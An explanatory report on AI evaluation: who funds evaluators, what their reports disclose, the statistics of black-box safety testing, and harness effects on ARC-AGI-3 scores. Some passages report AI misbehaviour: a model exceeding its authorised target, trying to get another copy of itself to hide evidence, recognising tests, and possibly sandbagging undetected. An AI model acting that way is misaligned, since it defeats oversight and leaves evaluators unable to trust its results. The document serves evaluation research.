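The scale's seven criteria cover where an organisation's revenue comes from, whether safety decisions are separate from commercial ones, whether outsiders audit its work, whether it publishes its safety rules, who sets its research agenda, whether it reports incidents and whether it discloses competitive pressure. Each criterion is worth up to three points, for a maximum of 21. Failure-First gives itself about 9, and in its longer report on the subject it gives no organisation a higher score.

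In its self-assessment, Failure-First acknowledges that nobody has verified its funding, that it has never had an independent audit and that no formal body oversees its safety decisions. The longer report also acknowledges that a single project produced all the scores, including its own.

Still, the score of 9 is weak evidence of independence. Failure-First chose the criteria, wrote the scale and did the grading. An unchecked claim earns two of the three points on each criterion, so an organisation could score 14 without outside verification. A project with no large customers also scores well on revenue without having resisted any pressure. Failure-First notes in its report that independence is easiest to achieve when resources are scarcest. None of the seven criteria measures whether an organisation's tests are any good.

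The project's two accounts also differ slightly. The shorter one says that no AI safety organisation scores above 6, apparently leaving out Failure-First itself, while the longer one gives other organisations scores of up to 7. A colleague who read both drafts would probably have caught this.

Failure-First also advertises paid attack testing, safety audits, advice and briefings, which it says are "grounded in this research". A potential client who reads that no competitor is more independent has a reason to hire it. But under the project's first criterion, no single customer should provide more than 30 percent of revenue. If Failure-First has no other income when it signs its first client, that client will provide 100 percent, and Failure-First will need at least four clients of equal size to meet its own standard.

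## What benchmarks and evaluations disclose about money and access

Readers can allow for a tester's conflicts of interest only if they know about them. For the leading AI models, much of the public record of who tested what comes from the developers' own system cards.

### What system cards show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. The remaining 166 or so average a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from a developer they helped to evaluate.

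A small set of foundations, companies and governments funded the evaluations, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. If 20 funders shared 100 links to evaluations at random, each would have five on average, and even one with 20 would be extraordinarily rare. If several had 20, chance would not explain it. But the funders' size may explain the concentration, since a foundation with billions to spend will support more evaluators than one with a few million. The concentration therefore doesn't show that any funder influences results.

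Shared funding makes agreement between evaluators less informative. If one foundation funds three groups that reach the same conclusion about a model, it may have picked them because they ask the questions it cares about, even if they worked separately.

The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. A study done in November 2024 would have missed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, for example. The study would also miss any evaluation that a developer commissioned and then left out of its system card. Counting evaluations also gives a one-day test the same weight as a two-month one.

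Developers can also change what they report without announcing it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources for evaluations of subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and was declining on some subjects, including environmental impact.

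Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The wording that Charnock and colleagues quote doesn't mention fees, so a developer could probably comply without revealing what it paid those third parties.

### What evaluation reports leave out

An evaluator can supply the missing information in its own report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each topic 0 for no coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for full coverage. They scored only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

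The 20 reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what they tested and 1.15 for explaining how they tested it. They averaged 0.35 for access and resources, with seven scoring 1 and none scoring 2. Their lowest average was 0.15, for "integrity", which covers how an evaluator got the job and who pays it. Seventeen reports scored zero in that category.

The three exceptions were all developers' own reports, two from Google and one from Cohere. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on integrity, even though these organisations have reason to advertise their independence. The scores cover only the reports, and a reader could have learned from METR's website that it takes no fees. But people quote and forward reports without the website, so the information needs to be in the report.

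Evaluators had received little advice to disclose anything about selection or pay. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 25 earlier papers on evaluation. Only 11 recommended such disclosure, while 19 recommended describing the test procedure.

Disclosures about access are easier to find than disclosures about money. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, METR wrote that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have performed badly on purpose without METR noticing. It also said it had limited information about the model. Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes both admissions to argue that testing through a public interface can't detect some risks. A low score for a dangerous skill is less reassuring if the model might have underperformed on purpose.

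In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured reporting across about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7 percent of the items they looked for. A program gathered this documentation from catalogues, code repositories and papers, so a fact published elsewhere would count as missing.

The researchers also found that 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, as they may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath. But readers often can't tell, because 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure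 lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In paired reports from third parties and developers, the third parties supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers supplied none.

### What the standards ask for

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions for the evaluation itself, while *Audit Cards* proposes a template for reporting the results. *Evaluation Cards* assembles existing records automatically because its designers expected evaluators would not fill in another form.

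The audit card covers how the auditors were selected, where their funding comes from and what incentives their pay creates. SecureBio applies AEF-1, which it helped to write, by refusing any funding that depends on results and by stating in every public report whether it received funding. An explicit statement that nobody paid the evaluator is much more useful than silence, because silence leaves readers unable to tell whether there was a payment.

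Evaluation Cards labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative. These labels help readers spot when a developer has tested its own model. But "third-party" covers a weekend project, a donor-funded nonprofit and a firm paid by a developer, so readers still need a separate statement about funding.

The audit card can miss free model usage. It covers how much computing, time and funding the evaluator had, so an evaluator could truthfully answer "$20,000 of computing" without revealing that the developer provided it. Adan and colleagues suggest further questions about such help, including whether it expires, whether the provider can withdraw it and whether it comes with conditions on use or publication.

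AEF-1 is more demanding about access. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to send a model any query, and ideally have access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the work. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received and for how long, and says if the access was too limited to support a judgement.

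However, AEF-1 assumes that the evaluator already has access. Two groups could both meet the standard on the same model even if one has a contract covering the next three models and the other would need a new invitation. Adan and colleagues designed a framework to capture this difference.

Readers also need to know who owns the test items and who can see them, which were separate questions in the FrontierMath case. SecureBio intends to say which of its tests it keeps private, which it shares and which are public. It doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores so that developers can't train for particular tasks. It adds "canary strings", unusual sequences of characters that make leaked items easier to find. The Evaluation Cards framework has headings for held-out sets, access to data and contamination (test items leaking into a model's training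 data).

Developers often read a draft report before publication. SecureBio lets them point out confidential business information but not remove unfavourable results, and it says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. The audit card's "review" feature mainly concerns independent checks of the methods, so a report could describe those checks fully without mentioning that the developer had commented on the draft.

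These promises cover SecureBio's model assessments, but SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of part of the company's risk report. A reader who knew only the general promises could assume that SecureBio is always free to publish. Each report should therefore state its own terms, even if the evaluator has a good policy on its website.

No outside body seems to have measured how often evaluators comply with AEF-1. METR, for instance, filled in its own checklist when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

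### Three disclosures compared

Evaluators differ in how they disclose their interests. The table covers Epoch AI's page on its funders, SecureBio's page on its practices and the disclosure in IBIB, Iterate.ai's business benchmark.

| | Date | Who pays | Free usage or early access | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 17 November 2026 | Names donors, mostly with amounts, and clients without amounts | Not listed on this page | Owns AI and semiconductor shares, but doesn't name them |
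| SecureBio | Undated, from 2026 | Promises to state in each report whether it received funding | Promises to list the versions it tested and the access period | Promises to disclose them in each report |
| IBIB | 2026 | Iterate.ai, which spent $245.99 on running the models | None | Competes with some of the companies it scored |

IBIB's disclosure is the most complete because it covers one small project with one payer. SecureBio's page contains promises, so a reader has to open each report to see whether SecureBio kept them.

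Epoch discloses the most of the three, but its donors are easier to assess than its clients. The page lists donations of $70,000 or more, while the list of collaborations and consultations may omit those worth less than $30,000. That is a small amount for Epoch, which receives grants worth millions, but it would pay for IBIB's model usage about 120 times. A small evaluator that used the same threshold could therefore leave out its largest client.

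The developers on Epoch's list are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI appears three times, for FrontierMath, the verifier for the Open Problems set, and a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" that the page doesn't describe. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit from this work mainly to subsidise its public research. Without the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether one developer supplies 1 percent of Epoch's income or 15 percent, the level at which some other professions would object.

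The page also lists the evaluation work for xAI. It omits the computing credits that came with that work, although Epoch disclosed them when it published the Grok 4 result. The page does list a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for computing. Such a grant reduces an evaluator's need for developers' credits, so disclosing it helps readers judge how much the evaluator depends on developers.

### A model disclosure statement

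The following statement is for WardNotes, an invented benchmark that tests how well chatbots summarise hospital records. It receives free usage from one fictional developer, Alder, and sells consulting to another, Birch.

> We last updated this statement on 1 November 2026, and it covers the previous twelve months. Our income was $800,000. Two foundations gave us $560,000, hospitals paid $120,000 for training courses, and Birch paid $120,000, or 15 percent of the total, for advice on its medical chatbot. Birch's contract ends in March, and we hope to renew it. Alder gave us free use of its models, which would have cost $18,000 at its published prices, and can end this arrangement with 30 days' notice. We paid $27,000 to run all the other models. We ran every model five times and report the average. Alder also let us test its newest model nine days before release. It could read our draft and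 ask us to remove confidential information, but it could not change our conclusions or delay publication. It asked for two changes. We corrected a version number, but kept a paragraph about invented drug doses that Alder wanted us to remove. We wrote and own all 400 test items. Anyone can download 300 of them with the answers. Developers receive the other 100 only as prompts when we test their models, and nobody outside WardNotes has those answers. We tested 13 models and published 12 results. We withheld the result for a Birch model because a fault in our software cut off its answers, and we will publish a corrected result by 31 January. The two employees who advised Birch took no part in the ranking, but our director both signed the Birch contract and approved the ranking. Nobody at WardNotes owns shares in a developer we rank or is discussing a job with one.

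Stating the dollar value of the free usage matters because the $18,000 gift would otherwise look like no payment. Alder supplied 40 percent of the model usage by value. The free usage would also have made it easy for WardNotes to give Alder's models extra attempts and keep the best ones, so the sentence about five runs is necessary too.

The withheld result looks bad, since WardNotes wants more work from Birch. WardNotes loses some trust today by admitting it, but readers now have a date on which to check the explanation. A statement that mentioned only the consulting income would have been accurate but hidden the most suspicious fact.

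A hospital manager could use the rest of the statement to decide what to check. She could rerun the 300 public items on Alder's and Birch's models at normal prices, but she can't check the director's role in approving the ranking. The statement only discloses that problem, which WardNotes should have fixed by asking someone else to approve the ranking.

### How people respond to a disclosure

Two well-known experiments outside AI suggest that disclosure can go wrong in opposite ways. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined each jar more closely suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In one version, the guessers knew that their adviser would earn more from a high guess.

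Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to encourage high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did, so disclosure made the advice more biased. The guessers discounted the advice somewhat after disclosure, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their guesses rose slightly.

The researchers suggested that an adviser who expects to be doubted may exaggerate to compensate, and that one whose listener has been warned may feel less obliged to be honest. Both explanations seem plausible for an AI evaluator with a disclosed client. But the advisers in the experiment were playing a short game with strangers and had no reputation to protect. An AI evaluator has more reason for restraint when others can publicly re-test its claims, so the experiment is a better guide to claims that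 outsiders can't check.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented trials of three fictitious drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

The doctors did respond to the quality of the methods. But the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had, and they discounted rigorous company trials as well as weak ones. It is hard to say whether they were wrong. Given Cochrane's findings on company-funded trials, some discount is reasonable even for a rigorous one, but nobody had told the doctors how large it should be.

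The hospital manager has the same difficulty with a score of 96 refusals in 100. If she learns that the developer paid for the test, she could treat the 96 as 95 or as 70, and the disclosure gives her no basis for choosing. Figures she can calculate with, such as Epoch's split scores for FrontierMath, would help more.

Voluntary disclosure can also put candid evaluators at a disadvantage. METR's critics built part of their case on social ties that METR had disclosed, and they would have had less to quote from an evaluator that had the same ties but kept quiet about them. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory, which would remove the advantage of keeping quiet. They also argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in the leading developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.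 They suggest that the public could get a summary or redacted version of an audit, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator get the full report.

### When an evaluator should step aside or sell

Disclosure is usually enough when readers can repeat the test. For example, Alder's free usage is a minor problem for WardNotes' 300 public items, because a suspicious reader can pay to rerun them. Disclosure may also be enough when a tie is trivial or the person with the tie did no work that required judgement.

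Recusal, which means taking the conflicted person off the work, makes more sense when a result depends on someone's opinion and outsiders can't see the evidence. Examples are the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic and WardNotes' director. In both cases, somebody else could probably have done the work.

Some organisations set rules on conflicts of interest instead of leaving the decision to the individual. Arizona State University's *Evaluation Committee Disclosure Statement* (2021) bars people from a purchasing committee if they or a relative have a substantial interest in any firm that may bid. The university applies the rule before anyone scores a bid, so nobody has to work out later whether the interest affected the score. A large university can replace an excluded member fairly easily, but a six-person AI evaluator might have nobody left and could instead ask another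 organisation to make the disputed judgement.

Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts. Recusal is less practical for ideological conflicts, because excluding everyone with a view on AI risk would exclude everyone who knows much about it. An evaluator could instead have two people with opposing views read the same evidence.

Recusal doesn't work when the organisation itself owns the shares, because every employee works for the owner. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would help it advance its mission when its work matters most. That is a sensible reason to invest in the industry, and the shares probably matter little for a report on electricity use. They would matter more if Epoch owned part of a company whose model it was ranking. Anthropic's standard rules out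 such holdings. Epoch could meet it by disclosing which companies it owns shares in and selling only its shares in developers whose models it scores.

Fees can also give the whole organisation a financial interest. Birch provides 15 percent of WardNotes' income, and at that level the director could leave Birch to colleagues. If Birch's share grew to half, every salary would depend on it, and WardNotes would have to give up the consulting or stop ranking Birch's models.

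## What a tester without inside access can show

An evaluator can disclose every payment and personal tie and still have weak evidence. Most outside testers have only black-box access. They can prove that a model sometimes fails, but showing that it is safe is much harder.

### One failure and no failures

Suppose a tester with an ordinary account asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and it gives her instructions. If it does so again when she repeats the request, and an expert confirms that the instructions are accurate, she has proved that the chatbot can fail in this way. The developer can dispute how often the failure happens, but refusals of other requests, however many, would not disprove that it can happen.

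She still has to rule out a false alarm, since the expert may have misjudged the instructions or the interface may have served a different model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses this as a ratio. If the test raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time, a reproduced failure is about 100 times as likely from a model that can give the dangerous answer as from one that can't.

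Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 independent requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. For any reasonably large number n of trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

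A failure rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. To lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million, the tester would need 3 million trials without a failure. These would cost about $250,000 if each were priced like a short answer from Claude Opus 4.1.

When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness also matters in chatbot testing, because a test can find no dangerous answers from an unsafe chatbot if its grader overlooks half of them.

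The limit also applies only to uses like those in the test. If all 300 requests are in English, the limit doesn't cover requests in Kiswahili. If the requests are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, the chatbot may treat all ten wordings of an idea alike. If it does, the tester has closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 10 percent.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a rate of 0 percent for the new model. Even a few dozen runs would be enough to show a real improvement on 48 percent. But zero failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 3 percent, which is a lot for an agent that runs thousands of times a day.

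### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur works at the research lab of a security company, but anyone can check her calculations. She objects to dismissing clean results altogether. If the harmful answer occurs either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. But if the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one.

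She also concludes that, at a rate of 1 percent, a clean result outweighs a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but it is easy to misread as meaning that a clean result could cancel out a proven failure. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of routine prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attacker would break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones, so one failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a harm that occurs 0.1 percent of the time. If the attacker could also break 85 percent of safe models, a failure would be much weaker evidence. Even an attack with a high success rate is informative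 only if it succeeds less often against safer models.

Real testers rarely know these percentages, but they can estimate them roughly by trying the same attack on models with known weaknesses and on models that have held up well. If the attack fails on a model with known weaknesses, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model is safe.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

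A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a 2026 paper, reports failures in about 5.5 percent of answers even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make answers least random. If a prompt produces a failure 5 percent of the time, one try will miss it 95 percent of the time, while 60 tries will miss it about 5 percent of the time.

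*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated answers to predict failures that a small test would miss. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer. They use the ten riskiest prompts to measure how this probability rises as prompts become rarer, then extend the trend to the much larger number of prompts that a model receives in use.

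In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy could help a developer decide whether to worry about a rare failure, but it is too rough to certify a particular rate. The forecasts rely on ten of those prompts and assume that future users will ask the same kinds of question. Most of the experiments also used the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, which many outsiders can't see. An outsider can instead estimate the risk by asking each prompt many times, but this costs far more.

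The forecast also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) draws on 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure would add about 61,000 failures to the forecast for a million similar uses.

### Small gaps in rankings

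Suppose two models take the same 500-item test and score 80 and 83 percent. A ranking will put the second model first, but the order could easily change with a different set of 500 items.

The standard error of a score s on n items is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives about 1.8 percentage points for the first model and 1.7 for the second. The standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so the 95 percent range for the true gap is roughly −2 to +8 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 22 percent of the time.

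The tester could get a clearer answer by using about 1,300 items, but she can also get more out of the 500 she has. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models item by item. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. If only the better model solves b items and only the other solves c, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

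√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The table shows three ways in which the same scores of 80 and 83 percent could arise.

| Items only the 83% model solves | Items only the 80% model solves | Standard error of the gap | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 68 | 2.5 points | −1.8 to +7.8 |
| 48 | 33 | 1.8 points | −0.5 to +6.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.2 points | +0.7 to +5.3 |

In the top row, the models don't tend to find the same items hard, so the paired comparison doesn't help. In the bottom row, they agree on almost every item, and the 3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

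The middle row is probably the most realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. By this rule, a 3-point gap on 500 items is inconclusive even in a paired comparison. Miller works at Anthropic and Wang at Meta, but their methods are standard statistics that give no developer an advantage.

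Repeating the test can narrow the range further. Part of the error comes from the choice of test items, and part from variation in a model's answers to the same item. Wang found that the variation in answers was usually the larger source of error in paired comparisons. In one example with 500 programming tasks, the gap between two versions of a model in training was 1.7 times its standard error, which is not quite convincing. Averaging the results from five successive stages of training raised the ratio to 3.5.

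When a test's items resemble one another, its results are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent items. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. A benchmark of 250 questions translated into ten languages has the same problem, because its 2,500 items are not independent.

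An AI grader that favors one model's writing style will do so on every test item, so adding items won't remove the resulting error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula in which this part of the error shrinks only when the tester adds more graders. If one grader's bias contributes 2 points of error, using four graders with independent biases would cut that to 1 point.

Most published error bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes both. In its tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as the usual method indicated.

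### What the public interface hides

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on tests done without inside access. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which had an interest in better access for evaluators. Developers had the opposite interest. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

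Their basic objection is that a model can receive more possible inputs than anyone could try. Testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss a failure that appears only after an unusual phrase. Someone with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for such phrases, or retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share.

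A black-box tester also can't see the training data, so she may not know whether a model worked out an answer or the answer was in its training data. A developer that knows the test could correct the model's answers to those particular questions without fixing the underlying flaw, and the tester would see an improvement even though the model had barely changed.

Safeguards are hard to judge from outside because a tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model itself or from a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. If only the filter is blocking harmful requests, the model may become dangerous as soon as someone gets around the filter.

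A tester without inside access can't test models that a developer hasn't released, including any that it uses only within the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even after release, filters on the public product can hide what a model can do, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for a reliable conclusion.

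Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that even evaluators whom developers invited in early usually had only black-box access, though some could also read the model's reasoning. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with little background information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. METR now has much deeper, employee-like access at Anthropic, but most evaluators have nothing similar.

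### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model detects it and behaves differently. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal the evidence.

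METR found it fairly reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch something worse. It also said that much less misbehaviour in a future model could be more concerning, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is coherent, but it makes a test that finds little misbehaviour very hard to interpret. METR said that nobody could settle the matter with a traditional test before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

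The rule of three also fails if a model has learned to refuse every dangerous request whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Three hundred refusals then come from a single decision, so they count as roughly one trial. Kaur makes the same point about any set of tests that a model answers with one strategy. More prompts won't help unless some of them look like ordinary use.

An outside tester can try to disguise test requests by mixing them with everyday work and removing phrases that sound like an exam, then compare the model's answers with its answers to an obvious test. A large difference would be good evidence that the model reacts to being tested, but a small one would be less informative because the model may have recognised both as tests.

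### The case for testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, argues that every useful audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor who reads the code and training records still has to see what the finished system does. Black-box tests also work on models of any design, so a tester can put the same requests to competing products.

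The paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a provider can change the model and the model may detect that it is being tested. But an outsider at least tests the product that people use, including its filters. If a hospital's chatbot invents a drug dose, the patient is in danger whether the fault lies in the model, the filter or the hospital's instructions.

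A tester without inside access is also freer to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A tester who buys access at the normal price doesn't need this approval but still has to follow the terms of use.

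This freedom makes outsiders well suited to reporting failures and comparing products on the market, but it doesn't help them show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Making a result checkable

A reader who doesn't know the tester needs some way to check her work. Seven practices help, though each has a cost.

An outside tester can write down her plan before she starts. The plan should state how many items and runs she will use, what counts as a failure and which comparison matters most. Otherwise she could make 20 comparisons and report only the one that looks interesting. Even if there are no real differences, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will look statistically significant by the usual test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that also fixes in advance how small a difference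 must be to count as none. The method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference.

A fixed plan makes it harder to follow up a surprising result, but the tester can still do so if she labels the extra work as exploratory. In red-teaming she can't choose every attack beforehand, but she can set the time limit and the scoring rule. If publishing the plan would help a developer prepare for the test, she can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it instead and later prove that she hasn't changed the plan.

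Keeping test items private helps prevent a developer from training on them, but it also means that few people can check them for mistakes, as with FrontierMath. Publishing the items lets anyone check them, though the answers may then end up in the next model's training data.

A tester can compromise by randomly splitting the items into public and private sets and comparing the scores, much as Epoch did with FrontierMath. But a small private set can reveal only a large leak. With WardNotes, the invented benchmark with 300 public items and 100 private ones, the gap would have to be about 9 points to rule out chance for a model that scores around 80 percent. The tester could publish the private items when they are retired, so that readers can at least check old results.

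Testers can also overfit their own methods to a test. If they try dozens of prompts on the same tasks and report the score from the best one, they will overestimate the model's ability. UK AISI avoids this by using one set of tasks to develop its prompts and tools and another to measure the result. This leaves fewer tasks for the final score.

A tester who records the exact, dated version of a model lets others test the same one. Brundage and colleagues report that new reasoning settings have broken evaluators' software without warning, and that some faults appear only after hours of testing. A tester can repeat a few fixed prompts at the start and end of testing to see whether the model has changed. But a dated version may differ from the one in the developer's app, and the developer may retire it before anyone can repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep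 access to old versions after newer ones replace them.

Repeated runs protect against a lucky result, but they multiply the cost. In a simple example by Miller, in which item difficulty is evenly spread, having the model answer each item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and further answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds in total. After a few repeats, the tester should therefore spend her money on more items, unless she is looking for rare failures. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less precise.

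Releasing the code and transcripts lets readers find mistakes in the grading and settings. But transcripts of dangerous answers could help criminals, and transcripts may also reveal held-out items. The tester can show any sensitive transcripts to a few trusted reviewers and publish the rest. She can also publish which numbered items each model got right without publishing the items themselves. Readers could then make a paired comparison, which they couldn't do with only two overall scores.

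Outside replication can catch errors that everyone on the original team made. Running the same code again mainly checks that the team reported its numbers correctly, so a stronger replication uses new items and a different grader. This costs nearly as much as the first study and usually attracts less attention. The two scores may also differ by chance. If a model's true score is 80 percent, two tests with different sets of 500 items will differ by more than 5 points about one time in 20.

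Before publishing, the tester can give the developer a fixed period to read the draft and point out mistakes. The tester decides what to change and publishes the developer's reply. This protects the developer from an unfair result caused by a wrong setting, but it delays the report and gives the developer time to fix the model's responses to the prompts in it. If the tester withholds some similar prompts, she can use them later to check whether the developer fixed the underlying flaw or only those responses.

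### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows why a developer's reply can be useful. A model must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a human. ARC Prize originally used the same simple harness (or scaffold) for every developer's models.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of the company's employees blamed the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and another to summarise long conversations. Sol's score on those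 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its complaint was specific and anyone could test it on the public games. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public games using two setups. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

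| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different levels of effort as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 36 points. Choosing the best of the six results matters little with the Provider Adapter, where they all lie between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, but much more with the Standard harness. Astra also did worse with the Standard harness at low effort than at none, which is strange enough to justify repeating the test.

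The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because every model gets the same help. The Provider Adapter better shows what customers can expect if they use the developer's own tools. But it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so ARC Prize knows less about how the model reached its score.

Many reports ignored the difference and compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. With the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7 percent is still eight times Sol's score, so the improvement was real. OpenAI's objection led to a second measurement, and ARC Prize now reports and labels both results on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

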